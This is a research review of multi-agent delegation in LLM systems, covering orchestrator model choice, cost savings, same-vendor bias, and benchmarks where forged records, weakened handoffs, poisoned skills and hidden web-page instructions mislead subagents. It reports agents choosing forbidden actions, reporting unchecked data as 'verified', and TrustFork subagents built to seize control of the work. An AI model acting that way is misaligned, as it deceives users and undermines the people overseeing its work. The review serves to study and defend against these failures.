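Before these runs, the researchers tried every model on a separate fifth of the tasks. Rules labelled each step with a skill, such as information retrieval or numerical computation, and each model's measured profile included its pass rates on seven skills. For each delegation, the researchers identified the main skill in the orchestrator's work so far and defined the best-suited peer as the one with the highest pass rate on that skill.

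| What the orchestrator had | Scored delegations | Chose the best-suited peer | GAIA score | τ-bench score | BFCL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% | 40.7% | 69.5% | 53.6% |
| Profiles from vendor claims and public leaderboards | 227 | 7.5% | 39.5% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Measured profiles | 250 | 20.8% | 40.3% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
| Summaries by two outside language models | 233 | 15.5% | 39.3% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
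| Measured profiles, by look-up only | 122 | 29.5% | 40.8% | 69.4% | 53.9% |

In the three middle conditions, the prompt contained a short description of every peer, and the orchestrator could also look up each peer's full profile. In the last condition, it had to look up the profiles.

Orchestrators given vendor claims and leaderboard results did no better than chance, since a random pick among ten peers would be right 10% of the time. This condition is the closest to a benchmark-reading skill, and its profiles were often hard to use. For example, the entry on tool calls for Claude Opus 4.7 contained a vendor's score of 77.3% on one benchmark, a note that the model had no published score on the current BFCL, and a guess at its ability based on the older Opus 4.1.

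A skill like Kellogg's is different because the agent loads it when it needs to choose. When Gao, Wang and colleagues tested look-up alone, they used only measured profiles, so nobody knows how well it would have worked with public scores.

The increase from 14.2% to 29.5% is partly circular, because the measured profiles contain the same statistics that define the best-suited peer. An orchestrator could find the right answer by looking it up, but still picked a different peer 70% of the time. Some of those picks may have been sensible, since the measure ignores price and counts choosing a cheap, adequate peer as a miss. The pass rates are also imprecise. Opus 4.7's rate for following a company's policies is based on 11 tasks, so one more failure would have lowered it from 82% to 73%.

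Orchestrators limited to look-up also delegated much less. The table's figures imply that they chose the best-suited peer about 36 times, compared with about 48 times for orchestrators with only names. Their percentage was higher because they made far fewer poor choices. The prompt may explain some of this. In all four informed conditions, it included advice on when to delegate and a warning against delegation that costs more than it gains. The names-only prompt had no such advice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of information from the effect of guidance.

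Final quality barely differed between the conditions. In a statistical model of all the runs, the informed conditions scored from 1.0 point lower to 0.1 points higher than the names-only condition, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

On some suites, orchestrators delegated so rarely that better picks could hardly have changed those scores. On τ-bench, they delegated 89 times in 7,260 runs. On BFCL, the orchestrators limited to look-up delegated 0.06 times per task. At that rate, raising the share of best-suited picks by 15 percentage points would change the peer on about one task in a hundred, and only some of those tasks would turn from failure to success.

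Effects on individual models were larger on GAIA, where delegation was more common. With look-up only, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40.6% to 57.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 4.5 to 6.8 points in every informed condition. Each combination ran only once, so some of this is noise.

### How much perfect delegation could add

Gao, Wang and colleagues also estimated a ceiling for average scores. If the orchestrator gave each whole task to the peer that was best at the task's main skill, and that peer succeeded as often as it did during profiling, average scores would rise by 26.9 points on GAIA, 15.3 on τ-bench and 31.3 on BFCL.

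These assumptions are mostly optimistic. The estimate assumes that the orchestrator always identifies the right skill, that its brief includes everything the peer needs, and that coordination adds no overhead. If peers reached only 70% of their profiled pass rates, the gains would shrink to 15.2, 6.4 and 19.0 points. However, an orchestrator that chose a different peer for each step might beat the estimate.

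Weak orchestrators account for much of the potential gain. MiniMax M2.5 scored 17% on GAIA and would reach 80% in this calculation if it delegated perfectly. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% as orchestrator, at about 6 cents a task, so a user who can choose the main model would gain more by switching to Gemini.

### Preference for the same vendor

Some orchestrators in DecisionBench favoured models from their own developer. By chance, GPT-5.5 would have picked GPT-5.4, the only other OpenAI model in the pool, 10% of the time. It did so 3.65 times as often, in about 19 of its 52 delegations rather than the expected five. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the next highest ratio, 1.85, but it made only 27 delegations. It picked its own developer's models five times, and chance predicts about three, which is too small a difference to show a preference. The evidence is firmer for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3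 Flash, which had ratios of 1.53 and 1.48 over 594 delegations each.

The preference was not universal. Anthropic's models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked Google's other model less often than chance predicts.

Chance is also a crude baseline because it assumes that all ten peers are equally good. Orchestrators from other developers sent a disproportionate share of their work to Anthropic's and Google's models, perhaps because of those models' reputation or because they suited the work. An experiment that changed the models' labels could distinguish between these explanations.

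### When the orchestrator must delegate everything

In DecisionBench the orchestrator could do the work itself and usually did. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator can only delegate subtasks or end the task. For each subtask it writes the instructions, selects the relevant context and tools, and chooses a model.

The experiment used 165 GAIA questions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator. In some runs every subagent used the same model, and in others the orchestrator chose the subagents' models from a pool.

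| Subagents | Accuracy | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash only | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 only | 71.5% | $0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 only | 67.9% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5 mini only | 67.3% | $0.28 |
| Orchestrator chooses | 72.1% | $0.70 |
| Orchestrator chooses, with improved instructions | 75.2% | $0.57 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the improved instructions by studying sample runs and revising the orchestrator's prompt over five rounds. Accuracy rose by three points, or five questions, which could be luck. Cost also fell by 18.5%, a more useful result.

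Randomly mixing the two single-model setups does at least as well as this result, which Ruan and colleagues present as a better balance of cost and accuracy. Sending a random 66% of the questions to the Gemini-only setup and the rest to the DeepSeek-only setup would cost 57 cents on average, with an expected accuracy of about 75.9%, slightly above the orchestrator's 75.2%. At 70 cents, a random mix would reach 78.3%, compared with 72.1% for the orchestrator with its original instructions. The orchestrator knew what each subtask involved, but this gave it no visible advantage in choosing a model.

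Models probably have little trouble reading a table of prices. *LLM Routing as Reasoning* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) gave a language model the specifications of 25 OpenAI models with the names removed. When asked for something cheaper, it recommended only models that were cheaper, although it left out between 7% and 20% of those that qualified. When given no preference, it should have recommended all the models or none, but in about half of 218 runs it picked a subset, usually favouring models with reasoning, long context windows and long outputs. A skill should therefore state what the agent is to optimise, because otherwise the agent may follow the model's own defaults.

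*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) also forbids the orchestrator to use tools or answer the task itself, and hides part of the material from it, so that its own knowledge doesn't inflate its score. The orchestrator assigns all the work to six small models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and is given a description of each based on public information. The benchmark has eight kinds of task, with 50 tasks of each kind, including competition maths, finding the cause of a software failure, and writing a long survey article.

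| Orchestrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 35.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 |

GPT-5.4 came first on six of the eight kinds of task. The best of the small models working alone, GPT-5 mini, averaged 24.4, so a good orchestrator scored roughly twice as high as any of its subagents could alone. GPT-5.4 still scored only about 10 out of 100 on software failures and on a treasure-hunt game in which it had to direct two kinds of helper. There is no score for GPT-5.4 working alone, so we can't tell whether it should have delegated at all. On three of four kinds of task, Haiku with subagents beat a single Haiku agent that could keep revising until it had spent the same amount of money.

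Gao, Jin and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 notes from earlier runs: general workflows, small tricks, and model cards recording how each subagent model had performed. Its scores rose by 0.3 to 6.5 points on four kinds of task. Removing the model cards lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, more than removing the tricks (1.8) or the workflows (1.2). As in DecisionBench, records of how models had done on similar work helped even when public descriptions were available.

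The same notes helped other orchestrators, raising 14 of 16 scores across four models. Notes from one kind of task gave mixed results on another. Haiku wrote better long articles with notes from any of the other kinds of task tested, but notes from other kinds of task lowered its web search score, in the worst case from 19.1 to 11.4. All the notes came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so they might help less on new work.

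### Which model should lead

SwarmBench's results mostly favour strong orchestrators, and AOrchestra found that using a very small one can lower accuracy. When Ruan and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash as orchestrator with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, but kept Gemini for the subagents, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 57.0%. Training Qwen on 2,000 example runs raised accuracy to 68.5%.

But the largest model is not necessarily the best at leading others. *Team of Thoughts* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at combining other models' answers on AIME, a US school maths contest, and MBPP+, a set of programming exercises, and averaged the results across budgets of two and three cents.

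| Model | AIME, alone | AIME, as orchestrator | MBPP+, alone | MBPP+, as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94.7% | 93.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.7% | 90.0% | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 93.3% | 26.7% | 83.2% | 78.4% |

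Phi-4, the seventh model, was weak in both roles. Qwen3-VL was nearly the best of the seven at maths when working alone, but the worst as a maths orchestrator. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b was a good orchestrator.

The small budgets are part of the reason. Wong and colleagues converted them into token limits, so expensive models could use fewer tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% on AIME with a budget of three cents and 46.7% with two cents. The models might rank differently with a larger budget.

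The samples are also tiny. Judging by the scores, the tests appear to have used 15 maths problems and 37 programming exercises, so GPT-5 mini solved just one more MBPP+ exercise than Gemini at the higher budget and the same number at the lower. These results and Opus 4.6's poor performance as a planner in the AgentOpt tests justify testing a mid-priced model as the lead agent, but they don't establish which model to use.

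### Using what comes back

Choosing a good subagent doesn't help if the orchestrator misreads or ignores its report. In SwarmBench, a language model judged each orchestrator on splitting up the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. Orchestrators got their lowest marks for combining, and weaker ones did especially badly at it. The judge's marks for combining correlated at 0.73 with a person's. Ranking the three skills by the judge's marks also assumes that it was equally strict about each.

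*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) shows how information goes missing. The orchestrator and subagent were the same model, so a difference between the two models could not have caused the loss. Each question required several facts, such as the publication years of five books. A single agent could search the web directly, while an orchestrator had to send a subagent to do it.

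On facts from before the models' training ended, a single agent and an orchestrator that had to delegate every item both averaged 77%. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrator 66%. When the orchestrator could decide when to delegate, it scored slightly lower, at 64%, partly because it answered some items from memory. GPT-5 had the largest drop, from 89% to 43% or less on recent economic growth figures.

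Some errors began in the orchestrator's instructions. One orchestrator looking up a new book, *The Calamity Club*, treated it as a film and asked the subagent for its release year. In other cases, the subagent's report left out a failure. One subagent couldn't open the World Bank's website and didn't report it, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Orchestrators also rejected correct answers. One subagent reported that a book had come out in 2016, but the orchestrator remembered 2022 and overruled it.

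Telling subagents to report failed searches helped only a little. The four models date from 2025, and the orchestrators had no search tool for checking doubtful answers. Current orchestrators in Claude Code or Codex can usually open the source themselves.

An orchestrator can give its subagents too little context or too much. On 50 GAIA questions, Ruan and colleagues got 86% when subagents received only their instructions, 84% when they received the orchestrator's whole context, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what was relevant. Returning too much to the orchestrator can also reduce accuracy. When Wong and colleagues returned the other models' full reasoning along with their answers, accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 95.3% to 78.7%.

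The number of models an orchestrator consults at once also matters. With 25 models to choose from, an orchestrator scored 82.8% on MBPP+ when it consulted two at a time and 60.3% when it consulted eight. Extending the list to 100 models did not lower the score as long as the orchestrator consulted only two.

### Deciding what the main model keeps

In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) removed the orchestrator's choice of model. In their version of Claude Code, from November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol leads every task and all the subagents run on one small model. They tried Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a workstation. On coding, they also tried MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. The results with Qwen were as follows.

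| Tasks | Solved by Sol alone | Solved with Qwen subagents | Sol's cost per task, alone | Sol's cost per task, with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $0.244 | $0.108 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 63 of 75 | 63 of 75 | $0.617 | $0.227 |
| DeepSWE | 29 of 50 | 29 of 50 | $2.110 | $0.704 |
| Search questions | 663 of 694 | 663 of 694 | $0.091 | $0.037 |

The frontier model's cost fell by 67% on DeepSWE, the set with the longest coding tasks, and by 59% on search, with no loss in performance on either. These figures exclude the cost of running Qwen. At one provider's prices, Qwen would add about 10 cents per DeepSWE task and reduce the saving to 62%. The work also took longer, with the median time on DeepSWE rising from 25 to 38 minutes.

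Savings were smaller on short jobs. On coding tasks that Sol could finish alone in fewer than 25 calls, the typical cost fell only to about 60%, and 11% of them became more expensive.

The laptop-sized model did just as well on DeepSWE, with 30 tasks solved at $0.71 each. When each model worked alone on 30 of these tasks, Qwen solved five and MiniCPM solved none. Anyone comparing their coding leaderboard scores would have expected a large difference, but there was almost none when the models worked as subagents.

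The reason is probably a short instruction that tells Sol to delegate investigation (such as finding the relevant code and reproducing the bug) and verification (such as running the tests), but to make the code changes itself. The instruction also tells Sol to ask for reports of at most 150 words, start independent subagents together, keep no separate task list, and check any fact before basing a fix on it. Gu and Lin tested DeepSWE with and without this instruction.

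| Subagents | Instruction | Solved, of 50 | Sol's cost, relative to working without either change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Qwen | No | 28 | 55% |
| MiniCPM | No | 22 | 51% |
| Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM | Yes | 30 | 34% |

Gu and Lin credit the instruction with about three fifths of the saving. It cuts the cost to 60% while Sol still runs its own subagents, and switching the subagents to Qwen then cuts it to 33%. But the split depends on the order of the two changes. If the switch to Qwen comes first, the cost falls to 55%, and the instruction then removes another 22 points, a third of the total saving. Averaged over both orders, the instruction accounts for a little under half.

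That is still a large saving from a few lines of text. The instruction also seems to protect quality when the subagent is weak. MiniCPM's team solved 22 of 50 tasks without it and 30 with it, though 50 tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely.

The savings also depend on how the main model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it edits and needs far fewer steps than Sol, so it has less routine work to hand over. With the small subagents, its cost fell only to 69% of the original, though it solved about 38 tasks instead of 34.

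*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) reports a similar limit on where cheap models help. Teams of only strong models did better than one agent but cost three to seven times as much. A strong leader with cheap planners, which only gather information, achieved 47.5% of that improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. According to Gu and Lin, the same study found that cheap models were not worth using when they had to write the code.

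These results suggest deciding how to divide the work before choosing a model for the subagent. If the main model keeps the difficult step, the subagent only has to search, read and run tests competently, which many cheap models can do, so leaderboard rank matters little. The subagent's ability matters a great deal when it does the difficult step itself. In AOrchestra, where subagents did all the work, replacing DeepSeek with Gemini raised accuracy by 12 points.

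The rule that Claude saved for Willison in July assigns substantial programming tasks to Sonnet, so the quality of the code depends on how well Sonnet programs. A model-selection skill can help more under this rule than in Delegent, where the main model writes the code.

If the job with 40 supplier contracts were divided much as in Delegent, cheap subagents would find and quote the notice clauses, and the orchestrator would work out the notice period from each quotation. The orchestrator would still depend on the subagents to find every clause and to notice a forged document.

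## When a cheaper subagent reads the evidence

Suppose the folder of supplier contracts contains a forged amendment that shortens one notice period from 90 days to 30. The amendment is dated earlier than the contract it amends, which a careful reader would notice. If a cheap subagent reads the folder and reports "30 days, as amended", the orchestrator can't tell from the report that anything is wrong.

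Delegating to a weaker model could make a whole system as unreliable as that model. This would happen if only the subagent sees the source, its summary omits the signs that something is wrong, and the orchestrator believes the summary. The orchestrator's ability to spot a forgery would then make no difference. The same applies to honest mistakes, such as a draft contract filed next to the signed one.

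If the subagent passes on a false claim with probability *r*, and the orchestrator accepts it with probability *a*, the system errs with probability *ra*. The argument depends on *a* being close to 1. If the orchestrator rejected half of the false claims it received, the error rate would be *r*/2, and the system would be safer than its weakest part.

### Forged records in a file store

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this with 180 invented facts. Each had a question with two possible answers, such as which of two characters designed a device. A genuine record in a store of files gave the right answer, and forged records supported the wrong one. Most forgeries carried two warning signs: they were dated earlier than the record they disputed, and they lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had. A wrong answer counted only if the model had answered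 correctly without the forgery.

In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 the cheaper subagent. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol was the orchestrator and GPT-5.6 Terra the subagent. The orchestrator either searched the store itself or had a subagent search it. Wang and Mannby enforced delegation in Claude Code by removing the orchestrator's file tools. In Codex, they could only tell the orchestrator to delegate, and they checked that it did.

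The table shows the number of wrong answers out of 180.

| Harness and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Cheap model reads alone | Cheap subagent reads for strong model | Subagent of the same tier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, single note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, single note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five documents | 99 | not tested | 122 | not tested |
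| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | not tested | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | not tested | 180 | not tested |
| Claude Code, correction notice without warning signs | 175 | not tested | 173 | not tested |

In the first row, Opus 5 gave one wrong answer when it read the files itself and 75 when Haiku read them. Sol often fell for the five documents even when it read them itself, so the clearest Codex result, 0 wrong answers against 44, comes from a different forgery. Wang and Mannby report only two failures in 1,080 runs by strong models reading alone, but that total excludes the forgeries that often fooled those models.

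They also built their own small harness, in which five pairings of a strong orchestrator with a weaker subagent failed in 553 of 900 runs, and three pairings of a model with itself failed in 11 of 540. In three further file stores (an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive), strong models made no errors on 59 questions when they read the files themselves, and 32 errors on 60 questions when they delegated to a weaker subagent.

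Wang and Mannby's figures don't quite support their conclusion that errors rise steadily as the subagent gets weaker. With Opus 4.6 as orchestrator, gpt-oss-20b led to 148 failures out of 180 and GPT-3.5 Turbo led to 118, although gpt-oss-20b is newer and scores higher on most benchmarks. An orchestrator that chose between the two by leaderboard score would therefore have picked the worse one for this job.

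### What the controls rule out

Delegation alone doesn't seem to cause errors. When the store contained no forgeries, the same delegation produced no errors on 180 questions in either product.

The comparison with a subagent of the same tier is more informative. When an Opus 5 subagent read the files for an Opus 5 orchestrator that could not open them, the orchestrator gave no wrong answers on the first two forgeries in the table. It still relied on a summary, so the 75 failures with Haiku were due to the reader's ability rather than the use of a summary.

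The wording of the brief is harder to rule out as a cause. A model reading alone had to choose between two named answers, whereas an orchestrator usually asked its subagent to summarise what the store said about the question. Wang and Mannby therefore ran a version in which the subagent received the original question word for word, but they could do this only in their own harness, and they give no separate failure rate for that version. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku failed on 136 questions when it read the store alone with the original question, though a vague brief may still harm a weak reader more than a strong one.

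Models also accepted the same forged report more often when it came back as a subagent's result (102 of 120 cases, 85%) than when it came as a message from another agent (18 of 39, 46%).

### What gets lost in a summary

Claude Code shows the subagent's report, so the researchers could see what Opus received. When Opus read the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue details in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned them in 96 runs.

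Opus gave the wrong answer after 54 of the 84 reports that omitted the warning sign (64%) and after 21 of the 96 that included it (22%). The second premise of the argument therefore held in slightly under half the runs. Even reports that included the warning led to far more wrong answers than the record itself, which misled Opus once in 180 runs.

These figures show only a correlation, because nobody controlled what Haiku included in its reports. Haiku may have mentioned the missing details mainly in runs where it was reading more carefully anyway. The pattern was also different for the single note, where Haiku's reports mentioned the warning sign in only 55 of 180 runs but the system failed just 20 times. The failure rates with and without the warning (7% and 13%) were too close to tell apart. The note usually didn't mislead Haiku when it read alone, so most of its reports probably gave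 the right answer and needed no warning.

Summaries lose qualifications even when nobody is attacking the system. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 workplace scenarios in which facts came with phrases such as "not confirmed" or "do not include in the final report". A model summarised each conversation for the next agent, and a judge scored how well the summary preserved each phrase, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). The average score was about 0.80 with no length limit and about 0.57 with a 25-word limit. In both cases, the summaries kept the facts needed for the task almost perfectly. The main models were GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, so newer ones may do better.

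This loss is a hidden drawback of short reports. Delegent's 150-word limit leaves more room than a limit of 25, but Gu and Lin also ask for "only the facts you need", and a subagent may not treat a doubt about a document as one of those facts.

A handoff can also keep a warning but weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a vendor summary needs security approval before anyone sends it. The handoff describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the summary. In one test, agents working from weakened handoffs chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. That rate fell to zero when the researchers restored the full warning, which said that the action must stop, what had to happen first, who could approve it, and what to do in the meantime.

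Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to put pressure on the warnings, and the next agent's rules allowed it to proceed when it saw only a caveat, so the 85.2% doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. The recovery after the repair is the more useful result. It may also help explain why Opus sometimes failed after a report that mentioned the missing catalogue details, since a passing mention isn't an instruction to distrust the record.

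### How readily orchestrators believe reports

In a simulation by Wang and Mannby, one agent misled a worker, which then reported its conclusion to a stronger model that could not see the source. The five models tested in the stronger role repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 cases where it had been fooled. When they also received the source, they made no errors in 780 runs. The first result is unsurprising, because a model with no evidence except one report has little reason to give a different answer.

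*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) shows how far a single error can spread in a longer task. Workers running on the same model divided up a value-added tax calculation, and the experimenters replaced one worker's record with a plausible but wrong one. Accuracy fell by 32 to 49 percentage points in the four set-ups with an orchestrator, including a fall from 83% to 34.5% in the two that had been most accurate.

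The harness checked every record's format and whether it cited a rule, but most runs that passed these checks still had the wrong answer. The system replaced the planted record in about 78% of cases, but often after other workers had used it, and the replacement could also be wrong. The test covers only 40 tax cases. Because the experimenters planted the errors, it shows how an error spreads but not how often one arises.

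*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the reader matters without planting any errors. A small model, the reader, summarised long documents, and a larger one answered questions from the summaries. On patient records, replacing a reader of about 1 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%. Increasing the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by only 12%. This agrees with the weakest-agent argument, because a larger answering model can't recover information the reader lost.

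When a summary was at fault, it contained a wrong answer 36% of the time, no answer 33% of the time, and incomplete information 30% of the time. An orchestrator can notice a missing answer and ask again, but it may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

But a small reader can also be good enough. On the same patient records, readers of 7 to 8 billion parameters working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o reading alone by four points. In a system for writing research reports, readers of 3 billion parameters kept 99% of a leading model's accuracy at 26% of the cost. These models are old, and nobody had tampered with the documents, but the results fit Gu and Lin's finding that small subagents caused no loss on ordinary coding and search.

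Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, agree about the reader but are more optimistic about the orchestrator. On a web research benchmark, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents beat teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents in all three model families they tested. They also found that orchestrators catch some errors by comparing reports. Errors from forgetting or ignoring earlier information occurred at a rate of 8.3% with an orchestrator, compared with 16% to 25% for a single agent.

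Kim and colleagues estimate from the text of the run logs that errors grew 17.2-fold when several agents worked without any coordination and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator combined their work. Error growth did not predict performance by itself once they accounted for other features of the teams, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. An orchestrator also needs more than one report on the same point to compare them, and the orchestrators in the forgery tests usually had no second reader.

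An agent can have evidence of an error and still not act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68, the log contained evidence of the error before the run ended, but in 60 of those the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch errors in time. A language model annotated the runs, and no human has checked its reliability.

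### Whether the weakest agent sets the limit

In the best-known result, Haiku alone failed on 136 questions and the system failed on 75. Opus avoided many of the errors Haiku would have made alone, so the slogan "only as safe as the weakest agent" is too strong for this result. With the single note, the system came closer to the weaker model, with 20 failures to the weaker model's 22 in Claude Code and 44 to its 58 in Codex. In all three cases, the system did much worse than the strong model reading alone and somewhat better than the weak one.

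It was also hard to predict which questions the system would fail on. With the five documents, it failed on 57 of the 136 questions that Haiku had got wrong on its own (42%) and on 18 of the 44 that Haiku had got right (41%). A tester could therefore learn from a trial run that Haiku is a risky reader for this store, but not which of its answers to check. Some of this unpredictability is due to randomness. When Wang and Mannby repeated a measurement on the same fact, the two results disagreed 13% of the time.

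For some forgeries, as Wang and Mannby recognise, the choice of reader hardly matters. Sol failed on the correction notice 172 times when it worked alone and 180 times when Terra read for it. Without the warning signs, the notice fooled Opus 175 times alone and 173 times with Haiku. Delegation does harm when the cheaper model misses a forgery that the stronger one would have caught.

It isn't always clear which agent is the weakest, either. In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby gave 18 models either a forged document or another agent's unsupported claim. Opus 5 accepted the document 91% of the time and never accepted the claim. Haiku 4.5 accepted the document 26% of the time and the claim 28% of the time. Models that were best at resisting claims tended to be the most easily swayed by documents. Opus was fooled by the forged documents more often than Haiku, but it was the safer reader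 of the file store, where it could search for other records and compare them.

The experiment also made checking harder than it is in ordinary use, where a Claude Code orchestrator has file tools and can open a document that seems odd. Because the facts were invented, they couldn't conflict with anything the model already knew, as a false claim about a well-known company might. And because each question asked for one of two names, an orchestrator had no good way to answer that the records disagreed, which the person with the contracts would want to know.

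The attack did not work when Wang and Mannby tried it in a code repository. They suggest this is because a single text search can verify a claim about code. Their data from the five documents are consistent with this explanation. Opus used its tools over an average of 6.3 turns when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated, so delegating gave it fewer chances to come across a contradiction. They treat the explanation as a hypothesis because they haven't tested what happens when a delegating orchestrator has to make one check.

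The weakest-agent argument is therefore strongest for jobs like the one with the contracts, where the answer depends on which document to believe and no test will expose a mistake. It is much weaker for coding, where the orchestrator can search the files and run the program.

### Safer ways to delegate reading

The most direct remedy is to use a stronger reader. In the cases where Wang and Mannby tried a subagent from the orchestrator's own tier, it removed nearly all the failures, though a stronger reader won't help with forgeries that fool strong models too. A stronger subagent still keeps the files out of the orchestrator's context window. It costs more than a cheap one, so it makes most sense for folders that outsiders can write to or that contain conflicting versions. A user could keep the cheap subagent for locating files and have the stronger one read the files the answer depends on.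 The results of He and colleagues also support spending money on the reader before upgrading the model that uses its summaries.

Another remedy is for the subagent to return original passages with its summary. In a test on 40 questions, Wang and Mannby required the subagent to quote the original record, and failures fell from 15 to 3. In Gu and Lin's search system, software checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the cited document and sends the result to the orchestrator. This catches invented quotations without an extra model call, but it can't detect a forged document that the subagent has quoted accurately.

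For the contracts job, the subagent should therefore give the orchestrator the notice clause, the document's name and date, whether anyone signed it, and the matching clause from any other version. It should also state the consequence of any warning, for example "do not use this amendment until someone explains its date". That wording is less likely to become a minor caveat than "the date looks unusual".

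A general warning may work as well as quotation. When Wang and Mannby added a check that said only that the store might be unreliable, failures fell from 15 to 1. With 40 questions, the difference between 1 failure and the 3 with quotation could easily be chance. Such a warning takes one sentence to write, but it could also lead a reader to reject genuine amendments. The test contained only forgeries, so it couldn't measure how often that would happen.

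The orchestrator can also check the source directly. When Wang and Mannby told it to read the record itself, it made no errors on the 40 questions. Delegent's rule about checking facts before a fix is a narrower version of this. This works only if the orchestrator keeps its file tools, and it should open the document the subagent cited and also look for others that conflict with it.

Delegation can still save money even with a direct check. Suppose each contract is 10,000 tokens long, and the relevant clause and document heading take up 1,000 of them. At Opus 5.5's input price of $4 per million tokens, reading all 40 contracts once would cost $1.60, while reading only the clauses and headings would cost 16 cents. Reading a second version of every clause would add another 16 cents. One undetected error can cost far more than these checks.

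When the subagent reports that a contract has no notice clause, the orchestrator can search the contract for words such as "notice", "terminate" and "cancel" and read the surrounding text. If the search finds nothing in a scanned document, the scan may have no searchable text, so the orchestrator should look at the page images before accepting the report.

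## Trusting a subagent because of its model name

The harness usually identifies a subagent to the orchestrator only by its model name, its tier, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. That label can influence which subagent does the work, which one checks it, and which answer is accepted when two conflict.

An orchestrator sometimes has good reason to consider a subagent's model name when deciding how much to trust it. In the forgery tests, Haiku 4.5 was much worse than Opus 5 at reading the file store, so it would have made sense to trust a report from Haiku less.

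An orchestrator's opinion of a model family can also be out of date. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had three models pick the best of three short blog posts on each of ten topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked its own post 45% of the time when the posts had no labels, 11% when they had true labels, and 51% when its own posts were labeled "Claude". The poor reputation of the name "Gemini" can't have come from Gemini 4, which was released a year later.

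The model name can also be false. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes services that resell access to well-known models, including endpoints sold under one model's name whose responses had the fingerprints of another. This doesn't establish that the sellers meant to deceive anyone. A name can also mislead without fraud, as when a provider serves a compressed version of the tested model or a harness substitutes a different model.

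Recent benchmark data can correct an outdated reputation, and proof of identity can expose a false model name, but neither shows that a subagent is doing what the user wants. A strong, correctly named model may be following malicious instructions from a web page it just read.

### How TrustFork changes the label

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustFork, a September 2026 benchmark of 1,890 tasks. In each task, an orchestrator has four subagents, called A to D. One has a private, risky goal: to ignore danger, carry out an attack hidden in the task's material, or gain control of the work. The other three follow the user's request. The orchestrator can't open or change files itself, so every change goes through a subagent.

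The tasks come from 30 scenarios, such as a poisoned skill or a web page with hidden instructions. Each scenario has 63 versions, which matches the number of combinations of seven label settings, three risky goals and three consultation rules. The rules either let the orchestrator choose how many subagents to consult or require it to consult exactly two or all four.

In one label setting, the orchestrator sees only the letters. In three others, it sees the subagents' true model names, tiers, or relation to its own family. The last three settings falsify this information by swapping two model names, reversing the tiers, or reversing which subagents are presented as members of the orchestrator's family. The harness still sends each subagent's work to the same model when the label is false.

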